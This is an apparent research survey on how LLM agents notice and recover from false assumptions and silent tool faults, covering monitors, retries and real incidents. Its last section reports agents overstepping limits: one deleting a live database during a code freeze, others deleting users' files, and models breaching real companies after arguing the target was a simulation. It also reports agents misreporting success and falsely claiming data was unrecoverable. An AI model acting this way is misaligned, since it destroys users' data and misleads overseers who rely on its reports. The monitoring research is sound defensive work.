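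### Schema without its checks

These results show that the whole harness works, but not how much the predictions contribute. To find out, Zeng and colleagues removed one part at a time and ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten ARC-AGI-3 games with the longest human baselines.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete Schema | 72.9% |
| No certification against past observations | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
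| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No prediction checks while acting | 52.4% |

Removing the checks during action did the most damage. In one game, the agent planned 43 actions on the assumption that it could use refuelling stations more than once. After the first action, the program predicted that the station would still be there, but the screen showed bare floor. Without the check, the agent carried out the other 42 actions and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of the actions taken by the version without these checks came after a mismatch in the same plan.

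Some of the smaller differences in the table may be chance. In the main experiment, Opus 4.8 with the complete harness averaged 84.8% on the same ten games, 12 points more than in this test. The limit of 2,000 actions per game can't explain the difference, because in the main experiment the model took no more than 1,000 actions in each game to clear all the levels it completed. Since two sets of runs with the complete harness differed by 12 points, the 10.6-point loss without certification is weak evidence that certification helps. The 20.5-point loss without the checks during action is more convincing.

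Even that loss doesn't isolate the effect of stating an expectation, because without the checks the agent executed long plans without stopping to look at the results. In an ordinary loop, an agent sees each observation before it chooses the next action, so it wouldn't take 42 actions without looking. Isolating the effect would require a comparison with an agent that stops after every action but makes no prediction. That agent might have seen the bare floor and changed its plan just as quickly, though it would have needed many more calls to the model.

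The method may also be harder to apply outside games. Zeng and colleagues assume that the current state and the action determine the result, so every mismatch means the program is wrong. A tool that sometimes times out would interrupt the plan at each timeout, even if the agent understood the tool correctly.

An unannounced change creates a different problem for certification. After the switch to cents, a program that treats all amounts as cents would contradict every payment from the previous year. To pass, it would have to treat amounts as dollars before the switch and as cents after it. An agent could write such a program, but the experiments tested whether it could discover rules, not whether it could revise one that had stopped being true.

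### Criticising the plan before acting

An agent can also look for mistakes in advance without predicting any observation. In *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), agents review each plan before carrying it out. They check it for three common errors that the researchers identified from earlier runs on other tasks: not checking an answer against every condition in the question, choosing an unsuitable tool, and reading sources too superficially. If problems arise while an agent is carrying out the plan, it writes a new one and reviews that too.

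On the 165 questions of GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and other tools, the method raised GPT-4.1's score from 46.1% to 58.2%. It scored 50.3% without the list of errors and 51.5% without the ability to make a new plan partway through. Reflexion, an established method in which the agent reviews its mistakes afterwards, scored 49.7%, so criticising a plan in advance without the list got only one more question right than criticising it afterwards. Most of the gain seems to require both knowledge of typical errors and the ability to replan.

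The reviewer found serious flaws in 74% of plans. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the reviewer's objections were sound. A good reviewer might usefully advise the accounts agent to check the balance after every payment, but the agent would still have to recognise that 9,997.50 was wrong.

### Plans that rely on assumptions

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, varied how much a plan could depend on facts the agent hadn't observed. Conservative agents used only observed facts and planned a short stretch at a time. Aggressive agents guessed every missing fact, planned all the way to the goal, and replanned only when the environment rejected an action.

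In the main task, the agent had to find a coin in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms were connected. The models were Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The aggressive and conservative agents solved similar numbers of problems, but the aggressive ones made far more failed attempts. Without information about likely layouts, they made only slightly fewer model calls than the conservative ones. When the researchers gave them accurate statistics, such as that one room lay east of another 86% of the time, they needed about 40% fewer calls than the conservative agents.

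The conservative agents never received the statistics, so this saving combines the benefits of having the information and committing to it. The statistics also came from the test problems themselves. Outdated statistics could have badly misled the aggressive agents.

Some of the aggressive agents wrote their assumptions into a formal description of the building, which a separate program used to calculate a route. Huang and colleagues found that these agents treated the statistics nearly as facts. But the researchers had told them to fill in every gap, and the format had no easy way to express "probably", so choosing the most likely connection was sensible. The experiment shows that an agent can state an assumption without testing it. If the accounts agent planned aggressively, it could write "amounts are in dollars" at the top of its plan and pay all three invoices without reconsidering,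 because the tool would never reject a payment.

### Agents with and without predictions

Some evidence that stating predictions helps comes from a different task, molecule design. In *WMLLM*, Li, Ran and colleagues (2026) had agents design molecules and predict each one's properties before submitting it for evaluation. They report that predicting first improved the final molecules and made the search more efficient. But training also rewarded accurate predictions, so the gain may come more from learning from many prediction errors than from writing the predictions down.

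*LAMB* (2026) reports a small effect from training a household agent to predict observations. The agent completed 185 of 200 tasks within 30 steps with this training and 177 without it. Within 50 steps, the difference was three tasks, so the training mainly helped the agent finish in fewer steps.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee better decisions. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try out actions in an exact copy of the environment before acting. The tasks included navigation, robot manipulation and box-pushing puzzles. Most of the models did worse on average with the copy available, and the GPT-5 models were the only exceptions. Some models almost never used the copy, while others misread its results or overrode them with their own reasoning. The study shows that agents make poor use of foresight,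 but it can't show whether they would notice a failed prediction, because the exact copy's predictions would have matched what happened next.

A model's own predictions are also limited when other people affect the outcome. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), an agent playing the board game Diplomacy chose between possible moves by having a language model predict the board after each. This helped when the model knew what the other players would do, but hardly at all when it didn't.

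Stating an expected outcome may also have no effect on the model's next action. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a test in which models stated their confidence and then chose whether to answer, with a penalty for mistakes. Telling them to base the choice on their stated confidence left their decisions almost unchanged. A model that writes "the balance should be 9,750.00" could ignore that figure in the same way, which is a good reason to have software compare it with the actual balance.

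In the closest test with faulty tools, Kraishan prompted models to check every result against their expectations and also found no benefit. But the models didn't have to write down an expectation before each tool call, so they could treat a wrong value as expected after seeing it.

None of these studies tests the simplest form of the method, a prompt that requires a written prediction before each call, in a setting where some calls silently fail. A fair comparison would include agents that write a comment of similar length after seeing the result, since any extra reasoning might help. It would also need runs without faults, to count false alarms.

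An agent that can look a fact up may not need to predict anything. *ACCORD* (2026) describes a second agent that intercepts each action that would change data and retrieves evidence for the values the action uses. This raised task completion by 6.0 and 2.2 percentage points in the two reported settings, compared with prompts that only told the main agent to explore and check its assumptions. Before a payment, such an agent could confirm the supplier's name and the amount on the invoice. It could also look up the unit, but the tool's description still says dollars.

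## Whether repeated sampling and external checks catch broken assumptions

Another way to look for a false assumption is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. The model samples each token from a probability distribution, so the same context can produce different answers. The more the answers agree, the more confident the model presumably is, so answers that differ may be guesses.

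Researchers call this a consistency check. The software can sample readings of the last observation or possible next actions. It puts samples with the same meaning into one group and calculates

agreement = size of the largest group / number of samples

It then raises a warning if the agreement falls below a threshold such as 0.8.

### Five samples, one assumption

Suppose the software samples the accounts agent five times, just after the agent has read the balance of $9,997.50. These five samples are invented:

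| Sample | Reading of the balance | Next call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harlow's $250 is still pending | Pay the second invoice with 400 |
| 2 | Harlow's $250 is pending, and the $2.50 is a bank fee | Pay the second invoice with 400 |
| 3 | The balance is out of date | Pay the second invoice with 400 |
| 4 | Harlow's $250 is still pending | Pay the second invoice with 400 |
| 5 | A customer's deposit has offset most of the payment | Pay the second invoice with 400 |

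The next calls agree perfectly, so a check on actions raises no warning. A check on readings does raise one, because the largest group, "pending", has only three of the five samples, an agreement of 0.6. The warning is useful if the agent responds by looking up the transaction. But if the software instead takes the majority answer, "pending", the agent sends $4.00. Every explanation in the table assumes that 250 meant $250. Right after the payment tool returned "ok", the readings would probably have agreed too.

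The samples miss the assumption because they aren't independent. Suppose that with probability s the model holds a false assumption that makes every sample wrong, and that otherwise each sample is wrong with probability q for reasons of its own. Then

P(all k samples wrong) = s + (1 − s)qᵏ

For s = 0.1 and q = 0.2, a single sample is wrong 28% of the time, and five samples are all wrong 10.03% of the time. More samples can't bring the second figure below 10%.

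Samples also disagree when nothing is wrong. If a model picks its usual next action with probability 0.9, five samples will all agree on that action only 59% of the time. Comparing whole runs would raise many false alarms too, since Kraishan's fault-free runs of the same task often ended in different states.

The solution-injection experiments by Engländer and colleagues provide some evidence from agent tasks, because each agent tried each task ten times. On most Terminal-Bench tasks, at least one of gpt-oss-120b's attempts used the planted solution, so comparing attempts would often have drawn attention to it. On about 95% of AppWorld tasks, none of the ten attempts used it. These were whole attempts rather than repeated samples from one point in a task, but they show that a model can make the same omission in all ten.

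### When two situations look the same

More samples also can't supply information that the context lacks. After a payment times out, for example, the agent can't tell whether the money has left the account, so it could go wrong by retrying or by not retrying. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, defines this problem formally. Let Γ(h) be what the agent sees after a history h, and let A(h) be the set of safe next actions. The agent can't be sure of acting safely if

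Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅

The two histories look the same to the agent, and no action is safe in both. One remedy is to give the agent a way to tell them apart, such as looking up the status of a payment. The other is to make one action safe in both. For example, retrying is safe if the server recognises a repeated request and doesn't pay twice.

Wang tested both remedies on Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each pair of runs used the same task, failure and model, and differed only in the tool's interface. In the verification tests, a tool could report success when the requested change hadn't happened, or failure when it had. Letting agents verify the actual state reduced wrong final claims by 27.8 percentage points over 144 pairs. The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek and 35.4 for Qwen, but zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already reported cautiously enough to avoid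 these errors.

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is some evidence that better models close the gap. But a cautious agent that reports "I can't confirm the payment" avoids a false claim and still doesn't know whether to pay again. In tests where a reply was lost after the action had gone through, interfaces that made retries safe reduced duplicate actions by 56.9 points, though the benefit was smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the other two models. All these workloads were built to include the failure that the remedy addresses, so the figures don't show how much an ordinary agent would gain.

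### Checking before a retry

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, combined both remedies in a wrapper around an agent's tools. It works as follows:

1. The wrapper sends the call with an idempotency key, a code calculated from the agent, the action, its content and the approximate time. A server that supports such keys carries out only one request per key.
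2. If the reply is a clear success or failure, the wrapper passes it on.
3. If the reply is unclear, as with a timeout, the wrapper waits briefly and then checks the postcondition against the actual state.
4. If the verdict is *true*, the action worked and the wrapper doesn't retry. If it is *false*, the wrapper repeats the call with the same key. If it is *unknown*, perhaps because the database hasn't caught up yet, the wrapper waits and checks again.

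The postcondition has to cover every part of the result. If an invoice record exists but lacks the amount, a check for the record alone will still pass.

The experiments used one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks, with 25 runs for each combination of task, fault level and method. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The comparison agent had instructions to retry failed calls without checking. The table gives percentages of runs, first for the comparison agent and then for the agent with the wrapper.

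| Task | Faults | Task succeeded | Duplicate actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 92 / 100 | 20 / 0 |
| Customer | Medium | 84 / 100 | 44 / 16 |
| Customer | High | 64 / 100 | 72 / 20 |
| Invoice | Low | 100 / 100 | 32 / 0 |
| Invoice | Medium | 96 / 96 | 52 / 16 |
| Invoice | High | 96 / 100 | 76 / 20 |

The drop in duplicates has a p-value below 0.05 in only four of the six settings, although Mansoor and colleagues describe it as significant in all of them. The comparison also favours the wrapper, because a careful agent might have checked the state without one. In a separate experiment on the customer task with medium faults, the agent with the wrapper succeeded in about 72% of runs and a version that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80%, so most of the benefit seems to come from the check. Mansoor and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with those in the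 table because the configurations differed.

The wrapper wouldn't help the accounts agent. The payment tool's "ok" counts as a clear success, so the wrapper would never check the balance. If a developer made it check after every payment, the verdict would be *false*, but the wrapper would respond by repeating the call. The server would ignore the repeat if it supported idempotency keys. Otherwise, it would send Harlow another $2.50. Retrying helps when an action didn't happen, but not when the agent has misunderstood what the action does.

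### Rules mined from normal runs

Somebody has to write those postconditions by hand. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, instead had a program derive rules from records of runs in which nothing went wrong. For each tool, it looked for properties that held in every recorded result, including:

- a field that always repeats an argument of the call, in at least two calls
- a number that is always positive, in at least three results
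- a field, such as a currency, that takes no more than eight different values, in at least four results
- two numbers f and g that always satisfy g = αf + β for the same α and β, in at least four results

The program also recorded which fields a tool always returns and their types. It produced 15,041 rules in under two seconds, without calling a model, from 400 normal runs in ToolMaze, the benchmark on which agents rarely recovered from silent faults. The researchers tested the rules only on tasks that the program hadn't used to produce them.

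When a result breaks a rule, the agent still receives the result, along with a short notice called a receipt. For example, a receipt might show that the temperature field contains text instead of an integer, and list the weather tool and a substitute as ways to recover. The agent may ignore the receipt. The table shows how many runs completed the task with and without the monitor.

| Setting | Without | With |
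|---|---|---|
| ToolMaze, silent faults, four DeepSeek and Qwen models | 35 of 320 | 90 of 320 |
| ToolMaze, silent faults, MiniMax M3 | 5 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Online shop, impossible order status, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Online shop, totals that don't add up, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| AppWorld, missing or wrongly typed fields, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 25 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
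| ToolMaze, no faults, two DeepSeek models | 74 of 114 | 74 of 114 |

In the first row, the monitor turned 62 failures into successes and 7 successes into failures. The prompt already told both groups of agents to check whether results made sense, so the receipts helped where general advice hadn't been enough. The gains come from settings where the fault usually prevented the agent from finishing. Panthi and Abdelfattah chose faults that their rules could detect in the shop and AppWorld, so those tests show whether receipts help but not how often the monitor finds a fault.

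The receipts seem to have helped mainly by listing other tools. In a further test, the researchers attached the same general warning to every tool result, whether or not it was faulty. Agents completed 43 of 114 runs when the warning came with a list of recovery tools, 30 when it came without one, and 29 with no warning. This suggests that agents needed to know which other tools to use more than they needed a warning. But a warning on every result doesn't identify the faulty ones, so an accurate warning might still help without the list.

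On ToolMaze, the monitor flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of normal results. If one result in 100 is corrupted, about 37% of its flags would be correct, compared with 2% of the suspicions raised by Kraishan's agents. It flagged only about 46% of faults that were modelled on real incidents and written by someone who hadn't seen the rules. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it found 83% of the faults that changed a field's value in a detectable way, but only 22% of those hidden inside plausible text.

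The monitor would detect the switch to cents if the payment tool returned the amount paid, because 2.50 wouldn't match the argument 250. But the tool returns only "ok". The monitor's rules compare each call only with its own result, so they can't connect a payment with a balance that another tool reports later.

### Repairs that pass a weak check

Once the agent detects that the unit has changed, it has to correct its calls and confirm that the correction works. A wrong correction can pass a weak test, such as a trial payment of zero, which would leave the balance unchanged whether the amount is in dollars or cents.

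*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when models repair programs after an update to Python, Node.js or SQLite. Many of the updates cause no error. For example, one made Python's function for adding numbers more accurate, so its results no longer matched totals stored in a ledger. In the main experiment, models assembled repairs from a fixed menu of code fragments, so the researchers could run every possible repair and use hidden tests to determine which were correct.

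Across 52 tasks, a check that used only typical inputs accepted an average of 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one edge input, written from the release note to trigger the documented change, reduced this to 6.5%. Both checks rejected 1.0% of correct repairs. The 41.0% rate depends on the mix of wrong repairs in the menu, and it fell to 27.8% when the menu contained more that failed visibly.

The edge input also helped with the repairs that models chose. With typical inputs, the check accepted 71 wrong repairs in 456 attempts by gpt-oss-20b, and with the edge input it accepted 8. Part of the improvement came from better repairs, since the model saw the edge input while it worked and its accepted correct repairs rose from 320 to 353.

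One edge input still tests only one point, so a repair with a slightly wrong threshold can pass there and fail elsewhere. When models wrote whole programs instead of choosing fragments, the edge input reduced the share of wrong programs accepted from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, counting only programs that ran without errors on the typical input. GPT-5.6-luna made few mistakes, but they were harder to catch, and the share fell only from 71.3% to 48.1%.

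The study also offers evidence on whether a model's checks share its misunderstandings. Chen and colleagues had models write their own test inputs and used the old program's outputs as the expected results. Tests by gpt-oss-20b accepted 33.9% of that model's own wrong repairs, while tests by GPT-5.6-luna accepted 8.3% of the same repairs. The researchers suggest this is because a model that misreads a release note writes tests that fit the misreading.

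Their later analysis doesn't support that explanation. On the 21 tasks for which every model had written valid tests, a model's tests accepted an average of 16.1% of its own wrong repairs and 18.7% of other models' wrong repairs. The test writer's ability seems to matter more than whether it also wrote the repair. The comparison covers only four models, but it suggests that replacing repeated samples with a second model would help mainly if the second model is better.

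### Rules that outlive the tool

A check can also reject correct behaviour because its rule is out of date. When Panthi and Abdelfattah ran their monitor on recorded responses from 427 public tools, it flagged 0.80% of the responses. Of those flags, 62% were for a field that hadn't appeared in the sample used to derive the rules. An upgrade that adds a field would therefore trigger a receipt on every call, even if the tool works perfectly.

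*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is stricter than a receipt, which leaves the agent free to use the result. Its software discards any result that fails the tool's postcondition, so the result never enters the agent's record of trusted facts. This keeps out bad data, but an outdated postcondition would also keep out every correct result from the new version of the tool.

The developer's wording can keep the rule useful for longer. For a year, the accounts agent's payments have satisfied the rule "the balance falls by the number sent". This rule catches the first wrong payment, but it also rejects the corrected one, because the agent sends 25,000 cents and the balance falls by $250. The rule "the balance falls by the amount on the invoice" catches the wrong payment and accepts the corrected one. A program that sees only calls and results can't derive the second rule because it doesn't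 see the invoice.

Models struggle to judge which old behaviour is still required. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-luna to write tests for other models' repairs and mark, for each test, whether the old output was still required. The full set of tests let through 7.0% of all possible wrong repairs. Keeping only the tests marked as still valid raised this to 15.7%, because the model had tended to reject the tests that exposed the change. Another model, qwen3.6, made the opposite mistake when it wrote a test requiring output that depended on a module Python had removed, so no correct repair could pass.

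### Cost and coverage

Checks that run as ordinary code can be very cheap. Panthi and Abdelfattah compared their monitor with a second model that reviewed each call before the agent made it, using 80 ToolMaze tasks and two DeepSeek models. Without either check, agents completed 29 of 160 runs at a total cost of $1.85. With the monitor, they completed 53 for $1.98, and with the reviewer, 35 for $11.09. Each extra success cost about half a cent with the monitor and $1.54 with the reviewer. The reviewer was adapted from another study, and a better-tuned one might do more. Reviewers also have only text to judge by, as did the model judges that were misled by confident closing messages.

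The next table applies the different methods to the accounts agent.

| Method | Extra work | Would it detect the switch to cents? |
|---|---|---|
| Five samples of the next call | Four more samples at each step | No, if they all assume dollars |
| Checking the state after an unclear reply | One lookup per unclear reply | No, because the tool returns "ok" |
| Rules mined from normal runs | Very little | Only if the tool returns the amount paid |
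| Comparing the balance with the invoice | One lookup per payment and a handwritten rule | Yes, if payments settle at once |
| An edge test for each release note | One test per documented change | No, because nobody announced the change |

The veto based on a model's hidden states also takes little compute, but it requires access to the activations and examples from the agent's own runs. For the accounts agent, the balance check is clearly the best choice. But a developer can't write such a check for every assumption, so it makes sense to start with actions where a mistake would do serious harm.

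### When to interrupt an agent

Even a correct alarm may be unnecessary if the agent is about to fix the error. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents using websites and desktop applications. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without outside help, typically in two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. In one run, an agent typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake on the next step and reopened the airline's page three steps later. Some recoveries took far longer, up to 78 steps.

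In 172 of the recoveries, the annotators found no point at which the agent recognised the error. The agent continued with the task until the problem was gone. A monitor that counts errors only when the agent mentions them would therefore underestimate how many the agent fixes.

Recovery rates on the desktop tasks ranged from 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so how long to wait for an agent to correct itself depends on the model. Duan and colleagues trained a predictor to identify errors that would persist. Depending on the model, it found 59% to 75% of them, and 28% to 30% of its warnings were about errors that the agent went on to fix. But annotators had already located the errors given to the predictor, and a deployed monitor would have to find them first.

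Duan and colleagues didn't interrupt any agents, so they haven't shown that interruptions do harm. The fault-free ToolMaze runs offer a little evidence on this question. The monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 114 runs. Overall, five runs failed with the monitor but succeeded without it, and five did the reverse. These differences could be ordinary variation between runs.

The decision also depends on what each mistake costs. Let r be the chance that the agent recovers by itself, W the cost of waiting if it doesn't, and I the cost of interrupting it if it would have. Interrupting is better on average when

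(1 − r)W > rI

At Claude Sonnet 4.5's recovery rate of 65.9%, this means W must be more than 1.9 times I. A word typed into the wrong box does little harm if left for a few steps. A payment to a supplier is hard to reverse, while stopping to look up a transaction takes seconds. The software should therefore stop the accounts agent as soon as a balance check fails, even if the agent would probably have noticed the problem itself.

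## Deployed agents that misread or ignored what their environment told them

Researchers planted nearly all of the faults in the experiments on agents, and Panthi and Abdelfattah acknowledge that none of their studies measures recovery from naturally occurring failures. Incidents with deployed agents involve natural failures, but their causes are often hard to determine. For example, an agent that wiped a disk could have misread a result, disobeyed an order or written a faulty command.

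### Attributing an incident to misread feedback

To blame misread or ignored feedback for an incident, an investigator needs evidence for four claims:

1. The agent's plan depended on an expectation.
2. The environment returned something that contradicted the expectation, and the model received it before the damage occurred.
3. The agent's next actions still relied on the expectation.
4. A sensible response to the observation would have prevented the damage.

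All four claims are true of the accounts agent if it reads the balance of $9,997.50 and then sends $4.00 to the next supplier. If it never reads the balance, the second claim is false, and the problem is that the agent didn't check.

The second claim is usually the hardest to establish because it requires the tools' raw output, which news reports rarely reproduce. A support thread for the code editor Cursor, *Agent gets confused when shell tool points at directory it removes*, shows why that output matters. When the folder that the agent's command line is working in no longer exists, commands fail silently or hang, and the agent ends up asking the user to run them by hand. A reply in the thread calls this "a bug on our side", since the tool never reports the missing folder to the agent, even though the agent appears to be ignoring an obvious problem.

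Misread feedback is also rarely the only cause of an incident. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) splits each incident into a trigger that starts it, an amplifier that spreads it and a concealer that hides it. An agent's misreading of an error is usually an amplifier, because something else had to fail first.

### A folder that didn't exist

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security firm Cyware, asked Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. The agent correctly noted that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files into it. From then on, it expected the new folder to exist. The AI Incident Database collects reports of the incident under *Incident 1178*.

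The command to create the folder failed. It is unclear from the reports whether the command printed an error message, so the agent may have ignored an error or the command may have failed silently.

The agent then moved the files. A move command generally treats a destination that isn't an existing folder as a new name for the file. If an agent moves a.txt, b.txt and c.txt to a missing folder called "project", it can end up with one file called "project" that holds the contents of c.txt. This matches Gupta's explanation, relayed by Slashdot, that each move overwrote the previous file. The first move did move a file, so it probably looked like a success, and the agent may have had no clear warning after the folder command. Listing the new folder would have exposed the problem.

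According to LatestLY, the agent reported that it had created the folder and moved the files. When Gupta couldn't find the files and asked for them back, the agent repeatedly tried to move them out of the nonexistent folder. Those attempts are the best evidence in the case that the agent disregarded feedback, though they came after the files were lost.

All of this comes from Gupta, who published it in a GitHub post that has since disappeared, according to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*. The news outlets seem to have relied on the same post, so their agreement is little extra evidence that the account is accurate.

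In a passage quoted in the forum thread *Another AI fail*, the agent wrote that the folder command had "likely failed silently" and that its moves had sent the files to "an unknown location". One reader objected that this made no sense. If Gupta is right, most of the files no longer existed, because later ones had replaced them. The word "likely" also suggests that the agent was guessing. A model that explains a failure afterwards can reread its transcript and write a plausible story, as an outsider could, and there is little reason to think it knows the cause any better. G. and Lindsey found that a model's internal signal of surprise had no effect on what it said about itself when they asked.

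### A database deleted during a code freeze

In the same month, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the software (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). The deletion is evidence of disobedience, because a freeze is an instruction rather than an observation. Nolan reports that the agent, when questioned, said it had panicked in response to empty database queries. It may have misread an empty result before the deletion, but the evidence for this is its own later explanation.

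The agent's next claim is better evidence of its beliefs. It told the user, Jason Lemkin, that he couldn't roll the database back because it had destroyed every version, but the rollback worked. The source for both is Lemkin's own posts, which ITPro quotes.

The agent was therefore wrong about the state of its environment while confessing to a "catastrophic failure on my part". The confession sounds candid, which might lead an investigator to trust the rest of its account. If Lemkin had trusted it, he might have given up on data he could still recover. It is worth testing an agent's claims about effects against the system, and investigators need the original log to check its claims about causes.

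### Folders that led to live files

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* recounts a 2026 case in which a developer gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, eleven repair jobs on software for analysing stock-options data. The developer told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten jobs went smoothly. The last required rebuilding an old test copy, and the agent expected that clearing it would delete only test files.

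The copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the developer's live files. Programs can use Windows to check whether a folder is a junction, but TechRadar's account doesn't show that the agent had received this information before it started deleting.

The cleanup followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes, when it should have deleted only about 7,300 of them. If it ran as a single command, as its speed suggests, the agent could not have reacted until it was over, because an agent can respond to feedback only between actions.

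The agent then registered the result and reported it in a message that began, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something." In the Gemini case, by contrast, the agent first announced success. The developer's Reddit post describing the loss, which was the easiest way to check what the agent had seen, is gone too.

### Error messages analysed as news

Wu's case is better documented. Wu runs a personal assistant built on language models, with about 40 scheduled jobs, and published a full analysis of each of 22 incidents. One nightly job reads around 290 notes in two stages. A model first extracts interesting points, which the software caches, and a model then looks for themes across those points.

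The second stage was meant to receive a list of findings. One night, a malformed character in a note cut a request short, and the server rejected it. A logging function wrote the error to the same channel as the results, so the cache filled with strings such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". From these, the second-stage model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The software sent this to Wu as a routine digest; no test failed and no alarm went off.

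The second claim is well supported here because the error text was in the model's context. The model even used it, but as a topic to write about. Wu blames the system, arguing that the model treated the error text as models treat any text they receive, and reports that sending diagnostics to a separate channel would have interrupted the chain of events. That does seem to be the simplest fix. But a person who received a page of error codes labelled as research notes would probably ask what had happened to the notes, and the model could have included that question in its response. It couldn't have fetched the notes again, since its job was to answer one prompt and not to choose further actions.

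Error text also appears in place of data outside Wu's system. Panthi and Abdelfattah ran their monitor on recorded responses from public tools, and some of the responses it flagged were marked as successful but contained server errors.

Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible" and counts four examples in which a language model turned bad input into false output. One doesn't fit that description, because the call to the model failed during a weekly review and an ordinary script produced text that looked like a review, then recorded that a model had written it. In another example, the model read an old system alert in the chat history and, when the user asked an unrelated question, told the user to change a security setting. Weeks later, similar advice turned out to be relevant to a different fault. Wu rightly doesn't count this in the model's favour, since the model had no grounds for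 the advice at the time.

The main limitation is that Wu and Claude, which helped build the system, also wrote the incident reports and classified the failures. No one independent of the project checked the classification.

### Real companies taken for a simulation

The clearest examples of models stating a contradiction and then disregarding it come from Anthropic's tests. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a piece of secret information in a fictional network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access but, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), set no limits on where the model could look.

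A misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, so the models received replies from real systems. Six runs were involved:

- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company in four runs. In two of these, it noted that the target appeared genuine but reasoned that it must still belong to the exercise, as Kumari, in *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests*, reports.
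- Claude Mythos 5 recognised early on that what it was considering would be a real attack. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and went ahead.
- An internal research model gained access to a real company's system, concluded that the system had nothing to do with the test, and stopped.

In at least four of the six runs, the model considered in its reasoning that the target might be real, but it stopped for that reason in only one. In the other three of those four, the model had clearly received the evidence but failed in how it interpreted and acted on it.

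One of Mythos 5's arguments was that the systems displayed the year 2026, according to Qazinform's *Claude mistakes real internet for simulation, breaches systems of three organizations*. The year was in fact 2026. A model whose training data ends earlier may find the current date implausible, but the date was poor evidence of a simulation. A real system would almost certainly show the correct year, while a simulated one could show any year, so

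P(2026 | real) / P(2026 | simulated) ≥ 1

and the date should, if anything, have made the model slightly more confident that the system was real. The observation was surprising to the model, and the model attached the surprise to the wrong explanation.

The models had good reason to believe the prompt, because such exercises are normally simulations. The main causes were the false statement in the prompt and the open connection, and people were responsible for both. But wrongly treating the system as real would have done much less harm than wrongly treating it as simulated, because stopping would have lost only one exercise.

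Financial Express' *How Anthropic's Claude AI 'gained unauthorised access' to 3 organisations* quotes Anthropic's interpretation that in most cases the models acted "while holding a false belief about whether the environment was real". They may instead have adopted whichever belief let them finish the task. These explanations are hard to tell apart from the models' written reasoning, especially in a run where the model first reached the correct conclusion and then argued itself out of it.

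In a follow-up, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario. They took harmful actions substantially less often, though still at rates Anthropic calls concerning, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. The improvement in conduct is encouraging, but because the environment was in fact simulated, the test can't show whether the newer models would recognise a real system.

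Anthropic is an interested party, and the news coverage is based on its disclosure. But Anthropic has the complete logs, so its account of what the models received and wrote is stronger evidence than the models' later explanations would be.

### Permissions, backups and instructions

The table separates the evidence of misread feedback from other things that caused the damage or made it worse.

| Incident | Contradictory feedback before the damage? | Other causes |
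|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Possibly, if the folder command printed an error | No check that the folder existed, and moves that could overwrite files |
| Replit | Not established, since the empty queries come from the agent's own account | Disobeyed code freeze, and permission to delete live data |
| Claude Code | Not established | Access to the live files, and no remote backup |
| Error messages as news | Yes | A logging fault, and no check on the cached text |
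| Anthropic's tests | Yes | A false statement in the prompt, and an open internet connection |

In the three cases of lost data, narrower permissions would have prevented much of the damage, whatever the agent believed. Replit's agent could delete the database only because it had access to it, and software that enforced the freeze would have rejected the command. Backups can reduce the loss from a year of work to an hour, though they don't prevent the mistake. The Claude Code developer's files were under version control, but the history was stored on the same machine, and the cleanup destroyed it too.

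Some dramatic losses have little to do with feedback. In a bug report from a Cursor user, *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, the agent had moved a project to another drive and correctly read that the move had worked. It then tried to delete the empty folder left behind, but misplaced quotation marks made the command delete everything it could on the main drive. The user had allowed the agent to run commands without approval, so nobody saw this one before it ran.

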